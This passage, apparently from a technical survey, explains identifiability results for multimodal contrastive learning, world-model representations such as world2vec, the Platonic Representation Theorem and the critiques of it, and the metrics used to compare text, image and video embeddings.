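Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove a version for modalities as different as images and text. Their model has four kinds of latent variable:

- Content, c, which is always the same in both observations.
- Style, k, which affects both observations but may change between them.
- Two modality-specific parts, m₁ and m₂, each of which affects only one observation.

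The two observations are x₁ = g₁(c, k, m₁) and x₂ = g₂(c, k̃, m₂), where c is the shared content, k is style, k̃ is a randomly altered copy of k, and m₁ and m₂ are specific to each observation. If the observations are a simulator's log and a video of a moving ball, the ball's position and velocity are content, its mass is specific to the log, and the wallpaper is specific to the video. The ball's colour would be style if the log had colour labels that were sometimes wrong.

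The theorem assumes that g₁ and g₂ are smooth and invertible, that all the latent variables are continuous, that the density of their joint distribution is positive almost everywhere, and that every style variable has some chance of changing. It also assumes that the number of content variables, n, is known. The encoders e₁ and e₂ output n numbers between 0 and 1, and training minimises

E‖e₁(x₁) − e₂(x₂)‖ − ½[H(e₁(x₁)) + H(e₂(x₂))]

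where H is entropy, which is highest when the embeddings fill the available space evenly. Under these conditions, the encoders recover the content as a block, up to an invertible function, and exclude everything else.

The proof first shows that a perfect solution exists. Encoders could extract the content and convert it to percentiles, as in the landing example, which makes the embeddings agree exactly and spreads them perfectly evenly. Every optimal pair of encoders must therefore agree exactly. The wallpaper can vary without any change in the log, so a video embedding that depended on the wallpaper would sometimes disagree with the log's embedding. The same reasoning excludes mass and any colour labels that are sometimes wrong. The embeddings also have to fill an n-dimensional space using only n content variables, so the encoders can't discard a whole dimension of content.

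This last step proves less than the theorem states. The revised version of *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with two content variables spread evenly over a square. It treats one variable as an angle, winds the square twice around a disc, then stretches the disc back into a square. This mapping is smooth, and it keeps the points evenly spread and nearby states distinct, but almost every point in the new square represents two widely separated states. If both encoders apply this mapping, they agree perfectly, so the loss is as low as possible. Cai and colleagues therefore claim only local recovery, meaning that the embedding distinguishes each state from its neighbours, and they list extra conditions that would rule out the double winding. *Aligned, yet distinct* (2026), which covers more than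 two modalities, still relies on the disputed step.

The counterexample seems correct, but there is little sign that ordinary training finds such solutions. In simulations by Daunhawer and colleagues, a regression on the embeddings explained 95 to 100% of the variance in content and none of the variance in modality-specific factors. Embeddings that merged distant states would have scored worse on content. The regression explained none of the variance in style when all the variables were independent, 56% when there were correlations only within content and within style, and up to 89% when style also depended on content. Daunhawer and colleagues expected both increases. Correlations reduce the effective dimensions of the content, which leaves the embedding with spare capacity that can encode style, and style that depends on content can be partly predicted from it.

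A separate gap is that engineers don't minimise this exact loss. Cai and colleagues show that the contrastive loss has a different second term, even with unlimited wrong answers, and that the same encoders may not minimise it.

### What captions break

Captions violate several of the assumptions. Words are discrete, so "red" covers a range of hues. People mention colour in some captions but not in others, so colour isn't reliably shared. People also make mistakes. Cai and colleagues cite a finding that in one large video dataset, more than half of the clips were paired with captions that did not match them.

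They model these problems as omission and alteration. A caption describes only some of the scene's meaningful variables and may randomly alter some of those. They then prove that the best encoders depend only on the variables that captions include and never alter, and recover those variables in the local sense described above. The image encoder discards the others even though the image shows them clearly. Collecting more captions of the same kind doesn't change this.

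Their experiments with computer-generated scenes show the same pattern. When the captions named only an object's shape, only the shape was predictable from the image embeddings, although the images also showed its position and colour. When the captions also gave the position, colour became partly predictable, because in this dataset colour depended on position. In simulations, however, leaving out variables whose distribution later shifted made a classifier more reliable after the shift.

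Real encoders may keep somewhat more than the theory predicts. Daunhawer and colleagues trained on images paired with descriptions that always gave an object's shape and rough position, but whose colour names matched the image only loosely. When the embedding had more dimensions than the content needed, it also represented colour. Text embeddings retained some information about which of five phrasings the description used. A small network could identify the phrasing from them with 48 to 80% accuracy, compared with 20% by guessing. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being discrete, since the theorem doesn't cover discrete factors. So a large encoder might learn something about speed from captions that mention it occasionally, but no theorem here guarantees it.

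### Adding a modality can shrink the shared part

Take the ball's log, video and caption, and treat the event "falls" as a variable of its own, although position and velocity determine it.

| Records that must agree | What they share |
|---|---|
| Simulator and video | Position, velocity, event |
| Video and caption | Colour, event |
| Simulator and caption | Event |
| All three | Event |

An encoder trained on simulator data and video of a ball can recover everything needed to predict its fall. If the designer adds captions that record only whether the ball falls, and requires all three records to have the same embedding, the embedding can retain only that fact. The new space covers more modalities but is useless for predicting where the ball lands. This follows from requiring exact agreement, so it would happen even with perfect encoders and unlimited data.

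*Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies views that each depend on a different subset of the latent variables. Its running example has six latent variables and four views. Views 1 and 2 share variables 1, 2, 3 and 5, while all four views share only variables 1 and 2. One way to keep every overlap is to train a separate encoder for each view in every combination that includes it, but the number of encoders grows quickly. Video alone would need 3 encoders with three modalities and 511 with ten.

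Yao and colleagues prove that one encoder per view is enough if each combination of views has its own *selector*, a list of zeros and ones that picks out coordinates of the embedding. Training compares only the selected coordinates and rewards selecting as many as possible whose values still match across views, so nobody has to know the size of each overlap in advance. For the ball, the video embedding could have coordinates for position, velocity, colour and event. The simulator's selector would leave out colour, and the caption's selector would leave out position and velocity.

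They also derive rules for combining blocks that the encoders have already recovered:

- The intersection of two blocks is always recoverable, so the event follows from the simulator-video block and the video-caption block.
- What remains of a block after removing the intersection is recoverable if it is independent of the intersection. Colour qualifies if balls of every colour are equally likely to fall.
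- The union of two blocks is recoverable if the intersection and both remainders are all independent of one another.

This is a good answer to the shrinking problem in principle, but the proof uses the same entropy argument that Cai and colleagues dispute, and it requires each view to determine all of its own latent variables. Finding the right selectors is also a hard search problem. Yao and colleagues supplied the correct selections in their main experiment, which used two images and a text description of each scene. A single training run then matched the results of two earlier methods, one for pairs of images and one for images with text. The method also needs the same fall recorded in several modalities at once. Recovering hidden structure from overlapping datasets collected at different times remains an open problem.

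### Velocity from several frames

The simulator and video share velocity only if the video encoder receives more than one frame. With a single frame, the map from states to frames isn't invertible, so the theorems above don't apply.

Two frames are enough to recover a falling ball's velocity if they show its position precisely. A tenth of a second after leaving a table 0.8 metres high, the ball is at 0.751 metres. One frame later, at 30 frames per second, it is at 0.713 metres. Dividing the change in height by the time between frames gives a vertical velocity of −1.14 metres per second, which is the true velocity halfway between the two frames. An error of one millimetre in either position would change the estimate by 0.03 metres per second.

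*Delay embedding* generalises this by using a window of successive readings in place of the state. Floris Takens proved in 1981 that 2d + 1 successive readings of almost any single smooth measurement determine a system's d-dimensional state. This requires the system to evolve smoothly, deterministically and reversibly within a bounded region. A frictionless pendulum has a two-dimensional state, its angle and angular velocity, so five readings of one typical measurement, such as the weight's distance from a fixed point off to one side, determine it. A video frame contains thousands of measurements, so fewer frames are usually enough.

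Takens' theorem also implies that some rule takes each window to the next and is equivalent to the true dynamics. It doesn't supply that rule, and its original form doesn't cover noise or outside forces. The theorem applies to almost any smooth measurement, but there are exceptions. For example, the brightness of a wall behind the pendulum provides no information about the pendulum, however many readings there are. A sequence of captions doesn't qualify either, because words don't vary smoothly with the state.

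### Recovering the state and recovering the rule

Suppose an encoder has recovered the state up to an invertible function r, so that z = r(s). Exactly one rule for the embeddings is then correct:

f̂ = r ∘ f ∘ r⁻¹

If the map r from state to embedding is invertible, a predictor can compute the next embedding by converting the current one back to the state, applying the true dynamics f, and converting the result to an embedding again. This rule may be hard to learn. If one coordinate of the embedding is the cube of the ball's height, for example, the predictor has to take a cube root, add the velocity times the time step, and cube the result.

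A correct prediction rule also doesn't guarantee that the embeddings contain the full state. An encoder could represent only the ball's horizontal velocity, which stays constant in flight, and a predictor that copied its input would then make no errors. The embeddings would still vary from fall to fall, so they wouldn't have collapsed, but they would contain no information about height.

To predict the effects of actions, a model also needs training data that includes actions. If nobody pushes the ball in the training data, every rule that predicts free fall correctly fits the data equally well, whatever it predicts about a push, and changing the encoder cannot resolve the ambiguity.

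The theorems on latent dynamics rely on fairly strong assumptions. Gresele and colleagues point out that the next moment can serve as the second view, and their result then covers independent sources that each evolve separately. The ball doesn't fit, since its next height depends on its current velocity. Xu's *Good Views Are Not Enough* (2026) mainly gives counterexamples to an assumption in Balestriero and LeCun's work on separately trained encoders, but it also summarises two newer results. In the first, David Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero prove that a state can be recovered up to a rotation if it has a Gaussian distribution and drifts randomly while being pulled back towards an average. A single fall doesn't match this setting, since it ends on the floor. In the second, Xiangteng Zhang and colleagues treat systems with actions, assuming a sufficiently flexible predictor and conditions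 on how the system mixes its states. The survey *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) notes that one well-known contrastive guarantee holds only if the similarity measure in the loss matches how positive pairs vary, which someone has to know or guess in advance.

World2vec is an attempt to turn this theory into a practical method. Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026), in *world2vec*, give the encoder a window X of three frames, which has to be long enough to determine the state. The dynamics network outputs a rate of change, which the model adds to the embedding in small steps:

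ẑ(t+Δt) = ẑ(t) + Δt · f̂(ẑ(t), a(t))

Training rolls the predictor forward for K steps and penalises the squared distance between each predicted embedding and the encoder's output for the frame that followed. A second term prevents collapse using either contrastive negative examples or SIGReg, a penalty that pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution. The method uses recorded actions but no rewards.

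Schmidt and colleagues measured the state and the rule separately. For the state, they trained a small network to read the true physical variables from the embeddings. For the rule, they predicted one second ahead and counted how often the prediction was closer to the true future's embedding than to 512 wrong ones. Some of their results, on a pendulum, a two-jointed arm and a cart with a pole, were:

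| System and collapse prevention | Steps predicted in training (K) | State variance explained (%) | Correct future chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, SIGReg | 1 | 98.3 | 32.5 |
| Pendulum, SIGReg | 20 | 98.3 | 85.5 |
| Arm, contrastive | 1 | 70.0 | 16.0 |
| Arm, contrastive | 10 | 96.3 | 98.6 |
| Cart and pole, SIGReg | 1 | 38.4 | 3.1 |
| Cart and pole, SIGReg | 40 | 38.9 | 37.0 |

Training on longer predictions greatly improved the rule for the pendulum but didn't change how well the state was recovered. For the arm, it improved both. For the cart and pole, the rule improved, but most of the state remained unrecovered. The cart-and-pole model still scored 89% on latent rollout consistency, which measures how well a model's predictions match its own later embeddings, so this score can be high even when much of the physical state is missing.

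Agreement between training runs was a poor guide to whether a model had learned the rule. The embeddings of LeWorldModel, an earlier JEPA world model, matched between runs at 99.5% after a linear map and a shift, but averaged over the three systems, the model chose the correct future only 1.7% of the time. The contrastive version of world2vec matched at 95.5% and chose correctly 70.7% of the time. DreamerV3, which learns from rewards, matched at only 43.4% between runs, yet it controlled the cart and pole far better than world2vec, scoring 899 out of 1,000 against 232. Good control on one task evidently doesn't require recovering the whole state reproducibly.

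Randomness in the system can make the state easier to recover. The theory behind world2vec guarantees recovery up to a linear map and a shift only if the state varies in every direction, and the state of a noiseless system may not. Schmidt and colleagues tested this on 71 simulated chaotic systems by adding random disturbances to the true states. With the largest disturbances, the median share of the state's variance that a linear map could recover rose from about 80% to 98%. They also replaced the dynamics network with a short list of polynomial terms, and for one system they show the equations the model learned for the latent dynamics from scrambled observations. To write these equations in the original coordinates, they first fitted a map from the embeddings to the true states, which are available from a simulator but not from a video.

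## A 2026 theorem on separately trained encoders and the objections to it

Most of the guarantees above for images and text depend on a training objective that compares the two. In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun published a theorem about encoders that never see each other's modality. They call it the Platonic Representation Theorem, after the hypothesis that models of text and images converge on one representation of the world. According to the theorem, separately trained encoders learn the same embedding up to a rotation if their positive pairs relate the same states of the world and the training objective has a best solution that is unique up to a rotation. Two critiques published the following month concern whether the best solution is unique in this sense.

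### Why the encoders would agree

The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states. Each modality records every state in its own way and never gives two states the same recording, so a positive pair of recordings corresponds to exactly one pair of states. One part of the training loss penalises the distance between the embeddings of a positive pair. The other part prevents collapse and depends only on the overall distribution of embeddings. Neither part depends on whether the recordings are pixels or words. If g turns a state into a recording and f is the encoder, the loss depends only on the combined function h(z) = f(g(z)), which maps a state z to its embedding.

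Two modalities with the same positive pairs therefore lead to the same optimization problem in h. If that problem has only one best solution up to rotation, and training reaches the optimum for both encoders, they learn the same solution up to rotation.

The solution is easiest to see in a small case. Suppose a ball has three equally common states: on the table, in the air and on the floor. A third of the positive pairs join table and air, and a third join air and floor. The rest join the table state to itself or the floor state to itself, equally often. The embedding is a single number, and whitening requires it to have mean 0 and variance 1. Two candidates are:

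| Embedding | On the table | In the air | On the floor | Average squared distance within pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 | 1 |
| B | 0.71 | −1.41 | 0.71 | 3 |

A and its mirror image (−1.22, 0, 1.22) are the only optimal embeddings. Reflections count as rotations in the theorem, so a video encoder and a text encoder trained on these pairs would learn the same embedding up to rotation.

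For larger worlds, we can treat the states as the nodes of a graph and link two states more strongly the more often a positive pair joins them. If π(z, z′) is the probability of a pair and p(z) is the probability of a state, the graph has the matrix

K(z, z′) = π(z, z′) / √(p(z) p(z′))

For the ball, K has rows (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½), and its eigenvalues are 1, 0.5 and −0.5. The eigenvalue 1 belongs to the constant embedding, which whitening rules out. A has eigenvalue 0.5 and B has −0.5. In k dimensions, the best whitened embedding consists of the eigenvectors with the k largest remaining eigenvalues, μ₁ to μₖ, and its loss is 2Σ(1 − μᵢ). This embedding is unique up to rotation if μₖ is strictly greater than μₖ₊₁, which is called a spectral gap. If the two were equal, an encoder could replace the eigenvector for μₖ with the one for μₖ₊₁ without changing the loss.

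### Different pairs and extra information

In practice, two modalities rarely have exactly the same positive pairs. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, after the best rotation, the root-mean-square distance between the two embeddings is at most

(2√2 / δ) · min(√k ‖K₁ − K₂‖₂, ‖K₁ − K₂‖_F)

where K₁ and K₂ are the two modalities' matrices and δ is the spectral gap of K₂. The first norm is the most that the difference between the matrices can stretch a vector, and the second is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

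Suppose the video has the pairs above, but a tenth of the caption pairs join states at random. The gap is 1 and the bound is 0.14, on a scale where 1.41 would mean no agreement. The true distance is 0, because random pairs shrink both remaining eigenvalues without changing their eigenvectors. The bound was also loose in 300 randomly generated worlds, where the error never exceeded 18% of the bound. The main practical lesson is that an embedding is fragile when the gap δ is small, because the bound divides by δ and so allows a large disagreement.

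Real recordings also contain nuisance, which no rotation can match across modalities. The paper defines an encoder's *scene-explained fraction*, which is 1 if the embedding depends only on the state and 0 if it depends only on nuisance. After the best rotation, the mean squared distance between two whitened k-dimensional embeddings is at least 2k(1 − ρ), where ρ is the lower of the two encoders' fractions. For example, if one of a text encoder's four dimensions depends only on wording and the other three depend only on the state, its fraction is 0.75. The error is then at least 2 out of a maximum of 8 with any image encoder.

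### Good views and bad views

Whether an encoder uses dimensions to represent nuisance variation depends on its positive pairs. The paper defines *good views* as two observations of states that are related in the world, such as two people's captions of one photograph. *Bad views* are two corruptions of a single observation, such as two crops of a photograph or two copies of a caption with different words hidden.

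If the caption is "a red ball tumbles off a table", both corrupted copies will often contain "tumbles", so representing that choice of verb helps the encoder match them. If two people caption the scene independently, one may write "tumbles" and the other "rolls", and an encoder that represents the difference is penalized. In a simplified model where corruption affects state and nuisance separately, the encoder uses at least one of its k dimensions for nuisance exactly when the corruptions preserve some nuisance feature better than they preserve the state's k-th best-preserved feature.

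Hiding more words doesn't necessarily help, because it can reduce captions of different scenes to the same few words, linking largely unrelated states. Hiding only a few words avoids this, but it rarely links two captions of the same scene, so the encoder needs far more data to learn that they belong together.

Balestriero and LeCun class next-token prediction, the standard objective for language models, with bad views. For a context c followed by token y, its loss is

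−⟨h(c), w_y⟩ + log Σᵥ exp⟨h(c), wᵥ⟩

where h(c) is the context's embedding, each token v has a vector wᵥ, and the angle brackets are inner products. The first term pulls a context towards the token that follows it, and the second prevents collapse, much as wrong answers do in contrastive learning. The positive pair is therefore the beginning of a text and its own continuation, which usually have the same author and style.

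The algebra is exact, but it doesn't prove that language models devote dimensions to style. The result about corruptions assumes one encoder for both members of a pair, while a language model has separate encoders for the context and the token. So the paper treats the poor alignment of language models as a prediction to test. Even perfect next-token training would determine the context embedding only up to an invertible linear map, which need not be a rotation.

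### The experiments

The first tests used Flickr30k, a collection of photographs with five human-written captions each. Balestriero and LeCun trained an image encoder on crops of 29,000 photographs and, separately, three text encoders of the same size on the captions. They then fitted a rotation on about 1,000 image–caption pairs. For new photographs, they counted how often the rotation ranked the right caption first among 1,000. They repeated this with DINOv2, a much stronger image encoder that Meta trained without text.

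| Positive pairs for the text encoder | Right caption first, own image encoder (%) | Right caption first, DINOv2 (%) | Scene-explained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions of one photograph | 4.4 | 24.6 | 0.80 |
| Parts of one caption | 2.7 | 13.3 | 0.66 |
| Text and its next token | 2.1 | 11.8 | 0.61 |

Guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. As a control, they trained a next-token model on pairs of captions of the same photograph, with each pair joined into one text. It scored 2.3% and 13.7%, so access to the caption groupings alone was not enough.

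The fractions explained by the scene follow the predicted order, but nuisance accounts for only part of the disagreement. With 32 dimensions, the maximum error is 64. The best text encoder had an error of 33.5 against DINOv2, and its nuisance made only 12.6 of that unavoidable.

Only the good-view encoder had its training settings tuned, which could have favoured it. This probably doesn't explain the difference, because every good-view variant that avoided collapse scored between 18 and 28% with DINOv2. The next-token model would have reached at most 14.6%, even if its training had been stopped at the point that scored best on the test data.

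A smaller experiment used video so that the pairs could be varied for both images and text. Good image views were different frames of a clip, and bad ones were crops of a single frame. Agreement was measured as the average overlap between an item's ten nearest neighbours in the two spaces, which is 0.01 by chance. It was 0.067 with good views on both sides, 0.059 with good text views only, 0.043 with good image views only and 0.039 with neither. But DINOv2 agreed more with the image encoder trained on crops (0.144) than with the one trained on frames (0.132). This fits the theorem, which predicts more agreement between encoders trained on matching pairs, because DINOv2 was also trained on crops. Switching one encoder to good views can therefore reduce its agreement with an existing model.

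At a larger scale, they trained a text encoder with 109 million parameters on the texts of 940 million web images. They compared it with existing models by their neighbour overlap with DINOv2 on 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia:

| Text model | Overlap with DINOv2 |
|---|---|
| Good views, 109 million parameters | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters | 0.154 |
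| Llama-3-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters | 0.151 |
| CLIP's text encoder | 0.124 |
| Next-token prediction, same texts and size | 0.111 |
| Bad views, same texts and size | 0.088 |

The good-view score of 0.184 is an average over three training runs. A fourth run, with a stronger penalty against collapse, scored only 0.121, but the average of all four (0.168) would still be the highest in the table. The agreement is modest in absolute terms, since a score of 0.184 means the two spaces share, on average, fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours.

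The paper's best-known claim is that good views need 42 times fewer samples than next-token prediction. A good-view encoder reached 0.109 after 21.6 million samples, and the next-token model reached 0.111 after 900 million. But nobody scored the next-token model earlier in training, so it might have reached 0.109 with fewer samples. Each good-view sample also contains three texts, so the saving in words processed is a factor of 14. In a cleaner comparison, with equal numbers of samples and a smaller encoder, good views scored 0.108 and next-token prediction scored 0.071.

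They also varied the share of good views from none to all. A formula fitted to 45 such combinations predicted caption retrieval in 85 new runs about as accurately as rerunning them with a different random seed would. It failed for much longer training, where it predicted 45.5% for an encoder with only good views that scored 41.8%.

The source of the captions affects the comparison with large language models. Each web image had three texts, two of them generated by LLaVA, a model that takes images as input. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder, so the text encoder indirectly received information from image–text training. In a smaller experiment, Balestriero and LeCun used only the original web text and a paraphrase by a language model without access to the image, and the overlap fell from 0.107 to 0.060. This weakens the comparison with Qwen, but not the comparisons with next-token prediction and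 bad views on the same texts.

Their follow-up paper, *Platonic Reasoning*, largely removes the problem. For each of 10 million Wikipedia sentences, a language model wrote two descriptions of one imagined photograph, which served as a positive pair. The resulting 109-million-parameter encoder scored 0.188 against a larger version of DINOv2, compared with 0.169 for Qwen2.5-72B. But the encoder's score fell to 0.166 when the researchers extracted its embedding by averaging over all the words, as they did for the language models. They also used a few hundred image–caption pairs to choose the prompt for the imagined photographs, although they trained no network on those pairs.

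To test the first paper's method in practice, Balestriero and LeCun built an image captioner from separately trained parts. They fine-tuned a language model to reconstruct captions from the text encoder's embeddings, with noise added so that it would tolerate imperfect matches. They then fitted a linear map from two frozen image encoders into the text space, using 30,000 captioned photographs. This map was the only part fitted on image–text pairs. On COCO, a different image collection, the captioner scored 0.838 on CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions and gives more weight to informative phrases. Two earlier captioners built on CLIP scored 0.91 and 0.92, but CLIP was trained on 400 million image–text pairs.

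In an earlier version of the captioner, a rotation scored 0.504 on Flickr and 0.802 on COCO, while an unrestricted linear map scored 0.531 and 0.635. The unrestricted map fitted the Flickr photographs slightly better but transferred much worse to COCO, as we'd expect if the two spaces have similar arrangements.

They also tried aligning the encoders without any pairs, using a published method that matches the shapes of two clouds of embeddings. With their text encoder, the correct label for a photograph was among the top five of 100 candidates 64.4% of the time, compared with 47.6% for the language model Qwen3-8B. The bad-view encoder did about as well as Qwen3-8B, at 46.7%, while next-token prediction on the same texts gave 20.3%. Much of the benefit here seems to come from using a JEPA rather than from good views.

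### When every pair shows the same state

In *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, Li (2026) points out that the spectral gap disappears if every positive pair records the same state twice, as two captions of one photograph do.

In the ball example, suppose every pair joins table with table, air with air or floor with floor. K is then the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all 1. A and B both have an average distance of 0 within pairs, so both are perfect solutions. The text encoder could learn A while the image encoder learned B. The squared differences between A and B for the three states are 0.27, 2 and 3.73, which average 2. Reversing the sign of B gives the same average, so no rotation helps. This is the largest error possible in one dimension after the best rotation.

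This holds for any whitened function of the state, and the ambiguity grows quickly. With 60 states and 8 dimensions, the set of best embeddings has 436 dimensions, and rotations of any one embedding account for only 28 of them. The best embedding is unique up to rotation if it has exactly one dimension fewer than there are states, but an encoder of photographs will have far fewer dimensions than that.

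The theorem is still valid, because its formal definition allows positive pairs to join different but related states, as in the original ball example. But it doesn't apply to two observations of one scene, the case that Balestriero and LeCun emphasise and use in most of their experiments. Li adds that captions violate another assumption, because a caption doesn't determine everything in the photograph. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge this, and state that none of their experiments meets the theorem's conditions exactly.

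Incomplete captions might restore a unique optimum. A caption that fits several scenes links them, and Li proves that the best encoder for such pairs is unique up to rotation if the resulting eigenvalues have a gap. But captions and photographs omit different things, so each modality could have its own unique optimum, and the two could differ.

The bound on the error caused by nuisance doesn't need a gap, so it still holds. It is a lower bound, so it can show that two encoders must disagree but not that they agree. For example, A and B depend only on the ball's state, so both have a scene-explained fraction of 1. The bound on their error is therefore 0, but their actual error is 2.

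Li accepts the experiments as evidence that better positive pairs improve alignment, but not as evidence for convergence up to rotation. This seems right, since the comparisons on identical texts don't depend on the proof. Li excludes the 42-fold figure because the two sides of that comparison also differ in how often the data repeat and in what counts as a sample.

*Platonic Reasoning* comes closest to a reply, though it cites neither Li nor Xu. It concedes that when pairs always show exactly the same state, every whitened function of the state is a solution. Its imagined descriptions avoid this case because the language model fills in details the caption left open, and so describes a somewhat different scene. On Flickr, training on imagined descriptions ranked the right caption first 30.9% of the time, compared with 24.6% for training on human captions of the same photograph. The paper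 attributes the gain to less caption-specific information in the embedding. Links between different scenes could also have contributed, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

The follow-up also proves that for any frozen image encoder, some set of text pairs would train the best-aligned text encoder possible. The proof doesn't provide a way to find these pairs, because constructing them requires knowing what can be predicted about the image embedding from each text. The researchers instead tried a few prompts and kept the one that worked best.

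### When the penalty rewards nuisance

Li's argument applies to exact whitening. Balestriero and LeCun instead trained their encoders with SIGReg's Gaussian penalty and assumed that the optimum would be unique in that case too. Xu proves that for certain objectives of this kind the optimum isn't unique, even when the pairs have a spectral gap.

Xu's smallest example has two scenes, each with two possible recordings, and a one-number embedding. An encoder that depends only on the scene can produce at most two values, which fit a bell curve poorly. An encoder that gives one scene's recordings the values 0.1 and 1.3, and the other's −0.1 and −1.3, fits much better. Separating recordings of the same scene adds to its loss, but the total is still below 0.369, while every encoder that depends only on the scene has a loss above 0.417. The best encoder must therefore represent some nuisance variation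 between recordings of the same scene. Swapping the values of one scene's two recordings can then give an equally good encoder that isn't a rotation of the first.

In a second example, with 513 scenes, 512 dimensions and exact whitening added to the Gaussian penalty, the best encoders still retain nuisance. However, half of the data come from two scenes, and the proof guarantees only that nuisance makes up more than 0.015% of the embedding's variance. With millions of varied photographs, an encoder that ignored nuisance could probably come much closer to a Gaussian, so the effect may be small in practice. The examples show that uniqueness cannot be assumed in general, but they do not show that a lack of uniqueness caused problems in the experiments.

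Xu also tested whether better alignment makes an embedding more useful for prediction. In a simulation, the probability of a word depended on the scene and, twice as strongly, on a detail that changed between views. A JEPA trained to match views aligned more closely with the scene than a next-token model did, but it predicted the word much worse. With a simple classifier and slightly noisy embeddings, its average loss was 0.674, barely better than the 0.693 of guessing, while the next-token model's was 0.387. When the detail had no effect on the word, the JEPA did slightly better. If a falling ball is matched to its caption, speed could be a detail that changes between views.

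### Why the proof doesn't extend to world models

The theorem's loss compares the two embeddings of a pair directly, so any difference between them counts as an error. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that this leaves out the learned, action-conditioned predictors that world models use. The positive pairs are also symmetric, so the theorem ignores the order of events, as does the argument of Huh and colleagues.

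Even a very simple predictor can break uniqueness. Suppose training on the original ball pairs also fits one number, c, and multiplies the first embedding by c before comparing it with the second. The best value of c is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, which gives both an average squared error of 0.75. A text encoder could again learn A while a video encoder learned B. Learned predictors don't always cause this disagreement, because different pair frequencies could break the tie. But a proof that covered learned predictors would need a different condition for uniqueness.

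## How similar separately trained text, image and video models are

Balestriero and LeCun give conditions under which separately trained encoders must agree. In existing models, the measured agreement depends heavily on the scale of the comparison. Models trained only on text and models trained only on images group things into similar broad categories, but their representations match much less closely in which particular items are most alike.

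### The hypothesis and its first evidence

According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even if their training data and objectives differ. They define this model as a representation of the joint distribution of the events that generate the data. They expect convergence partly because fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves models less room to differ. They also argue that a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. They noted a limit to convergence, since a touch sensor could convey an object's shape but not its colour.

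Huh and colleagues drew their 2024 evidence from two comparisons. Among 78 image models, the ones that did well on a broad set of visual tasks resembled each other more than the weak ones did. In the second comparison, which used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the image models, and the relationship was roughly linear. The agreement was low in absolute terms, though, and Huh and colleagues left open whether a score of 0.16, on a scale that goes up to 1, meant strong or weak agreement.

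### Three ways to score agreement

The score in question is the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score. It is the neighbour overlap from the previous section, for any number k of neighbours:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nₐ(i) ∩ N_b(i)| / k

Here n is the number of items, and |Nₐ(i) ∩ N_b(i)| is how many of item i's k nearest neighbours are the same in both spaces. Suppose a video encoder and a text encoder each reduce an event to one number:

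| Event | Video embedding | Text embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Ball rolls off table | 0 | 0 |
| Ball bounces | 1 | 3 |
| Ball lies on floor | 3 | 1 |
| Cat jumps off table | 10 | 11 |
| Cat lands | 11 | 10 |
| Cat lies on floor | 13 | 13 |

With k = 2, the neighbours of each ball or cat event are the other two events in its category in both spaces, so the score is 1. With k = 1, only "cat jumps" and "cat lands" each have the same nearest neighbour in both spaces, so the score is 2/6, or 0.33. Random neighbours would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.4 for k = 2 and 0.2 for k = 1. The embeddings therefore agree perfectly when k is large enough to include the rest of an event's category, but not much better than chance when k is smaller.

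Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the main directions in which the two sets of embeddings vary. Its linear form is

CKA = ‖Cov(a, b)‖² / (‖Cov(a, a)‖ · ‖Cov(b, b)‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. With one number per item, this is just the squared correlation, which is 0.94 in the example. It is high because the difference between balls and cats accounts for most of the variation.

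Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distance between every pair of items in each space and computes the rank correlation between the two lists. The correlation is 0.82 across all 15 pairs in the example. It is −1 among the ball events alone because the two spaces rank those pairs in opposite order, so the closest pair in the video space is the furthest apart in the text space.

### The same comparison with millions of items

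With 1,024 items and k = 10, an item's neighbours are the closest 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 items as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. For the image encoder DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the scores were:

| Items searched | k = 10 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

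In a small collection, the nearest image and the nearest caption to a photograph of a car might both belong to the only other car. A larger collection contains closer matches, so the nearest image may show another car in the same pose, while the nearest caption may describe the same model of car from another angle.

Chance agreement also shrinks as the collection grows, and 0.008 is still more than 10,000 times what random neighbours would score, so the two models certainly have something in common. But identical representations would have the same neighbours in a collection of any size, and pairs of models from one modality came much closer to this, scoring between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues kept k at 1% of the collection as it grew, the text-image score was stable. This suggests that the two models agree on broad categories but not on fine detail.

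They also tested whether agreement rises with language-model strength, as the hypothesis predicts, using 55 language models and the original 1,024 items. For recent models, agreement with DINOv2 levelled off when they measured strength by tests of science, general knowledge, arithmetic or logic. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement less accurately than the newer models' average did (R² from −1.75 to −0.58). When they measured strength by text prediction or commonsense sentence completion, the trend partly continued (R² of 0.49 and 0.30). This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than the drop in the larger collections, because the only image models were DINOv2 models of various sizes, which might themselves limit the agreement.

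The text encoders may have lacked information, since captions leave out much of what an image shows. To test this, Koepke and colleagues used Google's Gemini to write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Longer captions increased agreement, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. By then, CKA between text and image models was 83 to 92% of its level between vision models, while RSA was only 51 to 58%. Most of what the modalities share is in a few strong directions. Using only the top three in each space gave an RSA of 0.75, and adding the rest reduced it to 0.55.

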